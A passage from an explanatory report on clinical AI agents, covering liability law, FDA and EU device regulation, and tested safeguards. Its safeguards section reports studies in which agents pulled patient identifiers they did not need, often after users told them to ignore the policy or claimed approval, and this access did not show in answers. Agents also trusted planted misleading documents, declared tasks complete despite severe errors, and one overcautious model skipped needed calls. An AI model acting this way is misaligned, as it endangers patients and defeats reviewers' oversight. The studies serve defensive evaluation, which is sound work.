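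The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An agent that a hospital already uses may therefore remain under the old law, unless it is later changed enough to legally count as a new product. EU countries have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

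The directive normally excuses a developer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries have some freedom to remove this defence. The defence would be weak for a developer whose agent treats missing results as normal, because researchers have already documented that error.

The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Becker's Hospital Review cites a World Health Organization (WHO) survey from November 2025 in which only four countries in the WHO's European region, fewer than one in ten, had liability standards for AI errors.

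### What doctors, hospitals, developers and insurers want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest group representing American doctors, set out its position in three documents in less than a month. The first, on 13 October 2026, was a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, healthcare providers should identify the agent's clinical function, check the evidence and risks, define what the agent may do and who oversees it, and decide who is accountable. Under the framework, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm.

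The AMA followed this on 29 October with a liability framework that gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes the framework as building on the earlier guidance. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of AI's development and deployment is outside their control. The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

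The liability framework also targets indemnification clauses in developers' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses require one party to cover another's losses. In an invented example, a court awards a patient $1 million and finds the developer and the hospital equally responsible:

| Contract between developer and hospital | Developer pays | Hospital pays | Patient receives |
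|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnification clause | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Hospital covers the developer's losses | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Developer covers the hospital's losses | $1 million | $0 | $1 million |

A developer whose contracts shift all its losses to hospitals has less financial reason to fix a dangerous default setting, even though it is the party best able to do so. In practice, these clauses often have limits and exceptions.

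On 9 November, the AMA adopted a policy seeking more direct protection for doctors. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to shield them when an AI product injures a patient even though it was used as intended. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required doctors to use a particular product. AI companies would also have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* adds that the policy would protect doctors who choose not to use AI or decline to follow its advice.

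The AMA's example, which is close to the chest-pain case, is a plausible recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results and that the doctor may be unable to verify. The argument for protecting her is strong there. It is weaker if the screen clearly shows that a result is missing, because she then has the authority and the ability to prevent the harm, which are two of the AMA's criteria for accountability.

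Liability would also depend on how a new law defines "used as intended". If a developer's instructions require the doctor to check every input against the record, a doctor who skips one check may not have used the agent as intended. Developers could then write instructions that return most of the liability to doctors.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because a hospital can't easily identify flaws in an opaque system. But hospitals also choose where to use an agent, what data it receives and how much time staff have to review its work. Device makers oppose monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

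The disagreement is already affecting negotiations over agents. Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control the agents and who will be responsible for them. These issues are hard to separate because a hospital will not want to be responsible for an agent if the laboratory can change its model without the hospital's consent. Laboratories, in turn, can't easily answer for what happens inside a hospital's private records. Anderson also said that health systems are deeply concerned about using agents where the risk is high, so the dispute may slow the adoption of agents.

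In MedCity News' *Agentic AI Could Push Healthcare Into a Legal Gray Area, Attorney Says*, the lawyer Lily Li says it is unclear whether existing malpractice insurance would cover a claim over an AI agent's actions if no licensed physician was involved. She thinks this problem could arise even if the agent made the right decision and the patient responded badly to treatment.

Doctronic, whose prescription-renewal pilot in Utah comes close to this situation, has obtained malpractice insurance. Tanner reports that Anderson sees this as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability, and that Anderson said Utah was considering such an arrangement. Insurance makes an injured patient more likely to receive the money a court awards, which matters if the company is small. It does not establish whether the company, a doctor or a pharmacy was at fault, and a policy may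 exclude some harms.

### Three ways the chest-pain case could end in court

The agent's error could have come from the developer's design, the hospital's settings or the doctor's failure to check. In each case, the patient's lawyer would also have to show that waiting for the troponin result would have kept him in hospital and that earlier treatment would probably have protected his heart.

If the developer designed the agent to treat missing results as normal, and the hospital used it with the standard settings, the developer is most at fault. In the United States, the patient could argue that the design was defective or that the developer failed to warn the hospital. His lawyer could point to a safer alternative, such as code that calculates the range of possible scores and requests the missing result. The developer would probably reply that software is not a product, that its licence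 left the decision to the doctor, and that she approved the discharge. In England, the patient would have to prove that the developer was negligent, or sue the hospital for adopting the agent without proper tests. In the EU, he could sue under the new directive if it covers this version of the agent.

Now suppose the agent normally stops when a result is missing, but the hospital turned off this feature because staff complained about the number of prompts. The hospital would probably be liable for the injury in all three legal systems, usually for negligence. The developer might share liability if it offered the setting without explaining the danger. Under the EU directive, a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control can count as the manufacturer, but turning off a feature that the developer made optional would probably not make it one.

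If the screen showed "troponin: no result found" and the doctor approved the discharge without reading it, a court would probably find her negligent, and her employer would often pay the damages. Her licensing board could also investigate. But if the hospital expected her to review 120 drafts in an hour, or one every 30 seconds, it may be negligent too, because no doctor could have done the checks its safety plan relied on in that time.

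| Cause | Evidence the patient's lawyer would need |
|---|---|
| Developer's design default | Documents on how the agent handles missing values; the exact version in use that day; earlier complaints or failed tests; a workable safer design |
| Hospital's configuration | A dated record of the settings; the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it; the developer's instructions; results of any local tests |
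| Doctor's unchecked approval | A copy of what the screen showed; the time she spent on the draft; her workload; expert evidence on what a competent doctor would have checked |

More than one party could contribute to the same injury. The developer may have chosen a dangerous default, the hospital may have failed to test it, and the doctor may have missed a warning. In England and some American states, the patient can often recover the full amount from any one defendant who is liable for the injury, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. In other American states, some defendants owe only their own share, so the patient may lose part of the award if one of them can't pay.

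Most of the evidence in the table belongs to the developer or the hospital. American and English courts can order them to hand over relevant documents during a lawsuit, but not records that were never kept. If the hospital saved only "HEART score 2" and the doctor's approval, the patient may be unable to show whether the zero came from the developer's design or the hospital's settings. His claim against the doctor would then be the easiest to document, even if she had the least control over the error.

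## What do regulators require of these systems?

Whether an agent must be tested before it reaches patients depends largely on whether it legally counts as a medical device. American law exempts some prediction software if a doctor can check the basis for its advice, while European law has no such exemption. Neither jurisdiction has final rules specifically for clinical agents, so regulators have to apply older ones.

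### When American law treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exemption. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, the statute has four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

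1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

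The criteria concern what the developer intends the software to do, so the same code can be a device for one intended use and exempt for another. Software that advises patients directly can't meet the third criterion.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and, according to Chen (2026), replaced it with another version on 29 January. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that, under the revision, software that gives a single recommendation is still technically a device, but the FDA will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to apply the device rules. The software must meet the other three criteria, and its recommendation must be the only clinically plausible one. The FDA has not explained how it will decide whether only one recommendation is plausible, according to National Law Review.

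The revision also changed how the FDA treats urgent decisions. In 2022, the agency excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the limit now falls under the fourth criterion, because a professional who is short of time may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The National Law Review found that the old wording remains in at least one place, possibly by oversight.

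According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias that used to affect whether software met the third criterion. That removal is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which many doctors accepted faulty advice.

### Three versions of one sepsis system

Suppose a company sells the same sepsis model in three forms. The first shows a patient's risk and the test results behind it. The second sends a nurse an urgent alert. The third orders cultures and antibiotics. The FDA has not ruled on these hypothetical products, so the table applies the criteria as the guidance describes them.

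| Criterion | Shows a risk and its basis | Sends an urgent alert | Places orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met if it uses separate test results; doubtful if it analyses a stream of readings | Same | Same |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met | Doubtful, because ordering goes beyond displaying or analysing |
| 3. Advice to a professional | Doubtful, because it gives a single estimate | Doubtful | Not met, because it acts instead of advising |
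| 4. Basis open to review | Met if the doctor has time | Probably not met | Not met if nobody reviews the order first |
| Likely status | Borderline | Device | Device |

The first version has the best chance of exemption, but exemption isn't guaranteed. The FDA's new guidance includes an example of software that estimates the risk of death and complications after a lung transplant, but that risk is longer-term, whereas sepsis can kill within hours. The company could describe its product as a planning aid for the morning ward round, but that description would no longer match the use if nurses relied on the product to decide whom to treat immediately.

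CITI Program, a research-ethics training provider, warns that continuous outputs used as a pattern may fail the first criterion. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes from monitor readings is more likely to fail it than one that reads a single blood count.

An agent that drafts an order is harder to classify than one that places it. CITI Program says that order sets that follow a guideline typically satisfy the third criterion, so an agent that offers such a set after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis might qualify. But if the order takes effect unless the doctor cancels it, the agent is doing more than giving advice.

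A company usually needs FDA authorisation before it can sell software that counts as a medical device. For a moderate-risk product, the company often has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If no similar device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, as the maker of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool that estimates sepsis risk, did in 2024. High-risk devices face a stricter review.

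Once a device is on the market, hospitals must also notify both the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, of any death that the device may have caused or contributed to. They normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Staff can report only what they suspect, so the FDA may never learn of cases they miss.

### Why an agent fits badly into a change plan

Software changes often, and a new FDA review for every significant update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA expects the plan to describe the future changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

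A conventional sepsis model suits this arrangement because its inputs, output and purpose stay the same when it is retrained. The manufacturer might plan to retrain it once a year on records from the same hospitals and test it on 10,000 visits not used in training. It would release the new version only if sensitivity stayed above 60% and PPV did not fall.

An agent has more parts, and other companies control some of them. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic (the rules that decide which component runs next) can change over time. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the language model's supplier may update it after the device is on sale. The manufacturer can't describe a change in advance if it doesn't know what its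 supplier will alter.

Even a planned change of model can have large effects. In the mortality experiment by Hou and colleagues, the system flagged almost five times as many patients with a different language model in the deciding role. A plan that permitted "replacement of the language model" without retesting the whole system would have allowed this change.

Retesting the whole system after each change takes time. Suppose an agent has one language model, one set of instructions and six tools, and each of these eight parts changes twice a year. If each of the 16 changes needed a month of silent testing on live data, testing a year's changes one at a time would take 16 months. The manufacturer could test several changes together, but it would then be harder to tell which one caused a problem.

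The changes in a plan must also keep the device within its intended use. A more capable model might go beyond that use by suggesting antibiotic doses when the manufacturer had only asked it to explain a risk. The manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by staying on one version of the language model, at least until the supplier stops offering it. It could also limit the plan to the risk calculator inside the agent and return to the FDA for any other change.

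The PATIENT AI Act, a Senate discussion draft with no legal force yet, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the draft would also specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which fall under the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, the federal office for health-record technology. Comments are open until 1 December 2026.

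### The FDA's 2026 consultation

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper covers language-model agents and discusses agentic systems as a separate topic. The FDA stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and changes no policy. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

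The first idea is to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the levels of independence as non-directive information, action-directing information, supervised action and fully autonomous action. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) cites a health risk score as an example of low independence and starting a set of clinical orders as an example of high independence. A single agentic prediction system can both produce the score and start the orders.

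The three sepsis products would differ widely on the first axis but little on the second, since a falsely low score from any of them can delay treatment. The FDA's questions address part of this difficulty. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions one about how to weigh too much escalation against too little in software that sorts patients by urgency.

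The second idea is to evaluate such devices somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies evaluate doctors. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. Instead, developers would first test clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication on benchmarks, then confirm the results in conditions close to real care. Depending on the risk, this second stage could involve past patient data, a silent trial, simulated patients, review by clinicians or a randomised trial.

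The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a supplier can replace an agent's language model overnight, while a doctor's medical knowledge changes little in the month after an exam. The ASCENT results suggest that the first stage could also overstate an agent's performance if developers test its steps separately, so a useful benchmark would have to let early mistakes carry through to the final order.

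Crowell & Moring also report that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful systems to patients sooner, but it depends on monitoring to reveal any harm. Successful treatment, self-fulfilling predictions and unrecorded omissions can all distort the hospital measurements used for monitoring.

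Lawyers disagree about how big a change this would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* emphasises that the FDA is keeping its existing risk-based approach and intends to issue formal guidance. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts dramatic changes to the review process and almost certainly new legislation. These views are compatible, because the FDA could keep its principles and still need new powers to monitor products as it describes.

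### How companies and doctors replied

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, a report on the competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis structure, but the Chamber wants the FDA to refine it. The Chamber also asks the agency not to use the word "device" for software that falls outside the legal definition. It warns that a badly judged framework could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber is a general business federation whose members include device makers, so its letter doesn't represent the device industry alone.

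AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association, gave its view on monitoring in response to an earlier FDA request in 2025. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that AdvaMed and other industry groups considered the existing quality rules for manufacturers sufficient. AdvaMed also wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI-enabled devices. The argument about quality rules is plausible for a fixed image-reading tool but weaker for an agent, because the agent's manufacturer may not learn that a hospital's laboratory has changed a unit of measurement.

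Companies differ on how much they need FDA guidance. MedTech Dive quotes the head of Aidoc, which makes imaging AI, as calling guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical. The head of UpDoc, which uses agents to follow up with patients between visits, praised the paper and feared a patchwork of rules without FDA leadership. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman said "no one really wants to be the guinea pig," so many companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what it needs.

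Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be accountable for a device's safety and performance. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors are seeking the same division of responsibility in compensation law.

### The European Union: two laws for one device

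Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for medical prediction or prognosis is a device. The regulation doesn't exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so all three sepsis products would be devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis system would probably be in class IIb or III. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

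The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then comply with both laws, but can do so through one assessment and one set of technical documents. The AI Act is more specific than device law about matters such as training data quality, automatic logging and a design that lets people understand, override and stop the system.

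A hospital that uses a high-risk system is a deployer under the Act, with duties of its own:

- **Oversight.** It must assign people who have the competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system.
- **Data.** It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- **Logs.** It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.
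- **Incidents.** It must monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The oversight duty would help a doctor who has 30 seconds to review each draft, because a hospital that gives her so little time is not really supporting her. But the Act sets no minimum review time. Six months of logs may also be too few, because an injured patient can take much longer to find a lawyer and sue.

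Manufacturers report injuries under the device rules, normally within 15 days for a serious incident and 10 days for a death. Because device law already has this reporting system, the AI Act's separate reports for these devices cover only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses. The list includes emergency patient triage, so a triage agent that is also a medical device could fall under both headings, and its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

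The EU AI Act's high-risk duties generally don't apply to an agent that was in use before the date they take effect for it, unless its developer later makes a significant change to the design. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Medical device law already applies, regardless of whether the proposal is adopted.

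European law has its own version of a change plan for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the developer specified in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An unexpected update from a language-model supplier would not qualify for this exemption.

### The United Kingdom and China

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU directives. Under these rules, some decision software falls into the lowest class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in healthcare. It also runs AI Airlock, a scheme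 in which developers test products under supervision. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale have applied since June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

Before English hospitals switch a system on, they must also meet an NHS standard, DCB0160, which requires an organisation that deploys health software to appoint a qualified clinician as safety officer, record the hazards and explain how it controls them. The standard predates agents, but the hazard log is a natural place to record risks such as an agent reading a missing troponin result as normal.

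China's 2022 regulations for online healthcare are more direct. They require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription, forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and bar AI software from taking the doctor's place in a consultation. The third sepsis product would clearly break these rules if it prescribed antibiotics online. The regulations don't cover hospital wards, but ordinary Chinese law also reserves prescribing for licensed doctors. An agent could still draft advice for a doctor, but China's device regulator may then put it in the highest risk class if its algorithm is new to medicine.

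### Authorised devices and ADVOCATE

The FDA has authorised software that acts without a doctor's approval for each step. Some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes based on glucose readings. They follow a fixed control method with dose limits, and they don't choose tools or read notes, so they are not agents.

Generative devices have only started to move through the regulatory process. In 2026, the FDA gave Breakthrough Device designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it doesn't authorize sale. With both tools, a radiologist reviews the draft.

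The most direct attempt to build an authorised clinical agent is ADVOCATE, a programme announced in January 2026 by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder. It aims to develop an FDA-authorised agent that helps manage cardiovascular disease around the clock, including changes to treatment. According to ARPA-H, nobody had yet obtained FDA authorisation for such an agent. ADVOCATE also calls for a second agent to supervise the first after deployment, and this agent will need to avoid missing the same problems as the first. The programme is a plan to produce evidence, and its announcement contains no results from patients.

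### What device law leaves to hospitals

Much of the relevant software never goes to a device regulator. Billing and scheduling agents are outside device law, as is American decision support software that meets all four criteria for exclusion. Doctors can also paste a patient's results into a general chatbot not sold for medical use. Errors from a document summariser that is not a device can still reach a regulated prediction model.

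Some European hospitals can build devices for their own patients without the full approval process. They must still meet safety requirements, keep documentation and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. In the United States, a state can relax its own rules for a pilot, as Utah did for Doctronic, but it can't waive federal device law.

The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and members of one of its advisory committees have disagreed about where the agency's role should end. RAPS reports that some members thought manufacturers should be responsible for generative devices, while others thought responsibility should lie with the health systems that deploy them. One member, Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo, thought local governance was probably more important than national, because values often differ between places.

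Much of the risk depends on local choices, such as which records an agent can open and who receives its alerts. Apart from the duties above, hospitals mostly have voluntary frameworks to guide them. If a developer's instructions allow local tuning, a hospital could raise its sepsis threshold from 14 to 37 without asking any regulator.

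## Which safeguards have been proposed, and how well are they tested?

Hospitals make many of the choices that determine how risky an agent is, but published agents give them few examples of safeguards to copy. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) graded 49 papers on healthcare agents and found fully implemented guardrails against unsafe tool use and hostile instructions in only 3, partial guardrails in 14, and none in 32.

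Some safeguards are set before an agent is used with patients and limit what it can do. Others check the agent's actions as it works, and a third kind helps staff find and correct errors afterwards. Researchers have tested several safeguards of the first two kinds in simulations, but support for the third kind comes mostly from expert opinion.

### Permissions limited by task

Restricting which tools an agent can use prevents it from misusing the others. To calculate a HEART score, for example, an agent needs the patient's age and troponin result but not their name or address. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested whether agents avoid retrieving such unneeded details when they have access to them. Five language models answered clinical questions about 100 synthetic patients. One of the models' tools returned names and other identifiers, which most tasks did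 not require.

Three of the models often called this tool anyway. A strict written policy reduced their unnecessary calls to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. Most of the remaining risk came from users who told the agent to ignore the policy or claimed that someone had approved the access. In roughly half to nine-tenths of these calls, the identifiers did not appear in the final answer, so a reviewer who read only the answer would have missed the access.

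Software that checks each call before it runs worked better. In a test on calls proposed by one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a second model blocked every unnecessary call and wrongly blocked only 0.6% of the necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no errors, but only because it used the same labels the researchers used to mark the results. A hospital would have to write its own labels, and a wrong label could hide a test result the agent needs.

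Too much caution can also cause errors of omission. Under one of the written policies, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary calls but skipped 15.4% of the calls its tasks required.

### Tool calls from a fixed catalogue

Permissions control which tools an agent can use but not what it enters into them. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, describe agents that can't make up a value because they never write text. "System 1" is a psychological term for fast, single-step judgment.

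Ordinary code turns each request into multiple-choice questions. The first asks which tool in the catalogue fits, with "none of these" as an option. The next questions ask which value belongs in each field. For numbers and names, the options come from the request and the tool's specification. A decision model gives each option a probability, and the code builds the tool call from the answers. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it.

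The researchers compared six such agents with nine language models that can run on a hospital's own computers, each tested with and without extended reasoning.

| Measure | System 1 agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool, or correctly declined | 91.7% to 97.0% | 95.2% at best |
| Tool calls with an invented value | 0% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Handled a missing required value correctly | 86.2% to 93.7% | 5.7% at best |
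| Declined requests that no tool could serve | 87.0% to 94.5% | 41.4% to 97.4% |
| Made no call for a request they could have served | 1.0% to 3.3% | 0% to 36.5% |

The difference in handling missing values may be smaller in a hospital. The language models received only the request, without being told to ask for missing information, and the test did not include the most capable commercial models. The 157 tools were for medical imaging and biomedical research, not bedside risk scores.

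A System 1 agent can still take the wrong value from the request. Each agent did this in two to six cases, filling a missing field with a number that belonged elsewhere. If the request for the man with chest pain included last year's troponin result, the agent could use it without inventing anything. The agent also leaves optional fields at their default values, so if the catalogue listed troponin as optional in a HEART calculator, with a default of 0, the agent would again treat a missing result as normal.

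### Abstention and escalation

An agent that lacks information can ask for it or pass the case to a person. Vera Zúñiga's bounds method uses a calculation to decide when to do this, but most agents rely on the language model's judgment. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, defines abstention strictly. An agent has not abstained if it orders a drug and then adds a warning, or if it silently picks a default. A crash doesn't count either, because the agent didn't decide to stop.

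Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the same 200 sets of incomplete clinical evidence. For each set, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for more information or defer to a clinician. The models' choices differed for 137 of the 200 sets. For one model, Qwen, the researchers also compared well-chosen extra information with random information. The choice of information had a clearer effect on whether Qwen made a diagnosis than on whether the diagnosis was right. Asking a sensible question may therefore make an agent more willing to act without making it much more accurate.

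The wording of the option to decline also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 declined to answer more than 50% of questions with no correct answer choice when that option was labeled "NA", but only 25% when the label meant "I don't know". A hospital therefore has to test abstention with the exact wording its agent will use, and retest it after any change.

Abstention also takes up staff time. If an agent handles 200 patients a day and refers 15% of them to staff, someone has to review 30 cases a day. If nobody has time to do so, the safeguard delays those patients' care.

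### Approval and independent checks before an action

It makes sense to require human approval for actions that are hard to undo and let the agent do more of the others alone. Staff can cancel an order for a blood test until a nurse draws the blood, but they can't take back a dose of antibiotics. Dinc and Ardic suggest that an agent monitoring patients after surgery could retrieve and assess laboratory results by itself but should consult a clinician before changing a dose or ordering a scan. Approval has the weaknesses of all human review, so an automatic check should come before it.

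In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested checks that run just before an agent writes to a patient's record. Six agents worked on 48 synthetic cases, with tasks such as recording who had heard about an urgent finding. Forty-three of the cases also had a second version, in which an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The agents handled each version under three levels of protection. An error counted as severe if it could have had immediate consequences for the patient's care.

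| Protection | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Permissions, rules and a second language model as checker | 13.2% |

The rules checked, for instance, whether a cited report existed and was current. In one run, a scan showed a clot in the patient's lung, and nobody had told the treating doctors. The agent recorded this correctly but added that someone had communicated a different finding, which came from the previous day's X-ray. A reader might have concluded that the doctors already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination. The agent removed the statement about the X-ray and asked for someone to report the clot in person.

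The full set of checks reduced severe errors by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of agent affected the severe error rate more than the safeguards did. With basic permissions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3.

About two-thirds of the blocks under the full set of checks were unnecessary. This did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks completed correctly, because the agents could revise their entries. But in one run, the checks unnecessarily blocked a summary four times and the agent never saved it, which in a hospital could leave a gap in the record.

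The checks worked less well against misleading documents. Even with all of them on, 17.4% of the runs with such a document ended in a severe error. The agents opened the document equally often whether or not they went on to make an error, so most agents had seen the false statement and believed it. More than half of the resulting false entries cited the document as their source. A rule that requires a statement to have a source can't catch an error in the source. A more capable checker, tested with two of the agents, did not reduce errors further.

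More than half of the severe errors occurred when the agent reported that its task was complete. Eminovic and colleagues therefore suggest asking a person to confirm before the agent closes a task. Their main results combine all six agents in an exploratory analysis, and the effect was too uncertain to establish for any single agent. The cases were synthetic and in German, so the error rates may not apply to real hospitals.

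### Estimating the risk passed between agents

Doctors can't check every message that agents send one another, but a risk estimator could pick out the runs most likely to contain an error. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called IE-Prop. Some earlier methods assume that a doubtful message can only make the next agent's answer riskier, while IE-Prop also allows for the possibility that an agent notices the error and corrects it.

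For each message, the estimator learns two effects on the receiving agent's risk of error. One applies if the sender was right (d₀) and the other if the sender was wrong (d₁). Since nobody knows which is true, the estimator weights them by the sender's own estimated risk, r:

adjustment = (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

The estimator adds this adjustment to a score based on the receiver's own uncertainty and converts the total into a probability. The scores are log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% risk and −2 means about 12%. For example, if a receiver starts at −2, with d₀ = −0.5 and d₁ = 1.5, a sender with a 30% risk of error adds 0.1 and raises the receiver's risk to only 13%. A sender with an 80% risk adds 1.1 and raises it to 29%. The estimator then uses the receiver's risk as r for the next agent in the chain.

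Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents, built on small Qwen3 models, that answered school mathematics, medical exam and general knowledge questions. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing wrong from correct final answers to the medical questions. The estimates used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible words. The last column gives the results for PropUQ-MAS, an earlier method.

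| How the agents work together | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | PropUQ-MAS, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a sequence | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Each reads all earlier answers | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Specialists report to a summariser | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The estimates were little better than guessing with the smallest model. With the largest, IE-Prop did about as well as the earlier method on these questions. It usually beat an estimator that read only the last agent's answer, by about 0.05 on average across the study. Passing risk along the whole chain raised the average AUROC in the sequential teams from 0.631 to 0.655.

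These results are modest and come from questions with a known correct answer. No agent read a health record or placed an order. IE-Prop can score a message only after the receiving agent has responded, so it can't stop an error from reaching that agent. A hospital could still calculate the final risk before anyone acts on the answer. Ganguly and colleagues warn that the estimates don't guarantee safety in real use and could create false confidence. An AUROC of 0.79 might help a hospital decide which drafts to review first, but it isn't high enough to let the others through without review.

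### Why separate tests are not enough

A developer could test the record search, the risk model and the written advice separately, and all three could pass. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers and identified five assumptions of simple software testing that agents can break:

- **The same test gives the same result.** An agent may search for a troponin result in one run and skip the search in the next.
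- **Working parts make a working system.** A calculator can add correctly while the agent sends it the wrong patient's values.
- **Requirements are exact.** "Escalate when appropriate" has no single correct output for every patient.
- **The surroundings stay stable.** A laboratory may change a unit or return a result late.
- **A system that passes before launch remains correct.** New models, memories and hospital routines can change its behaviour.

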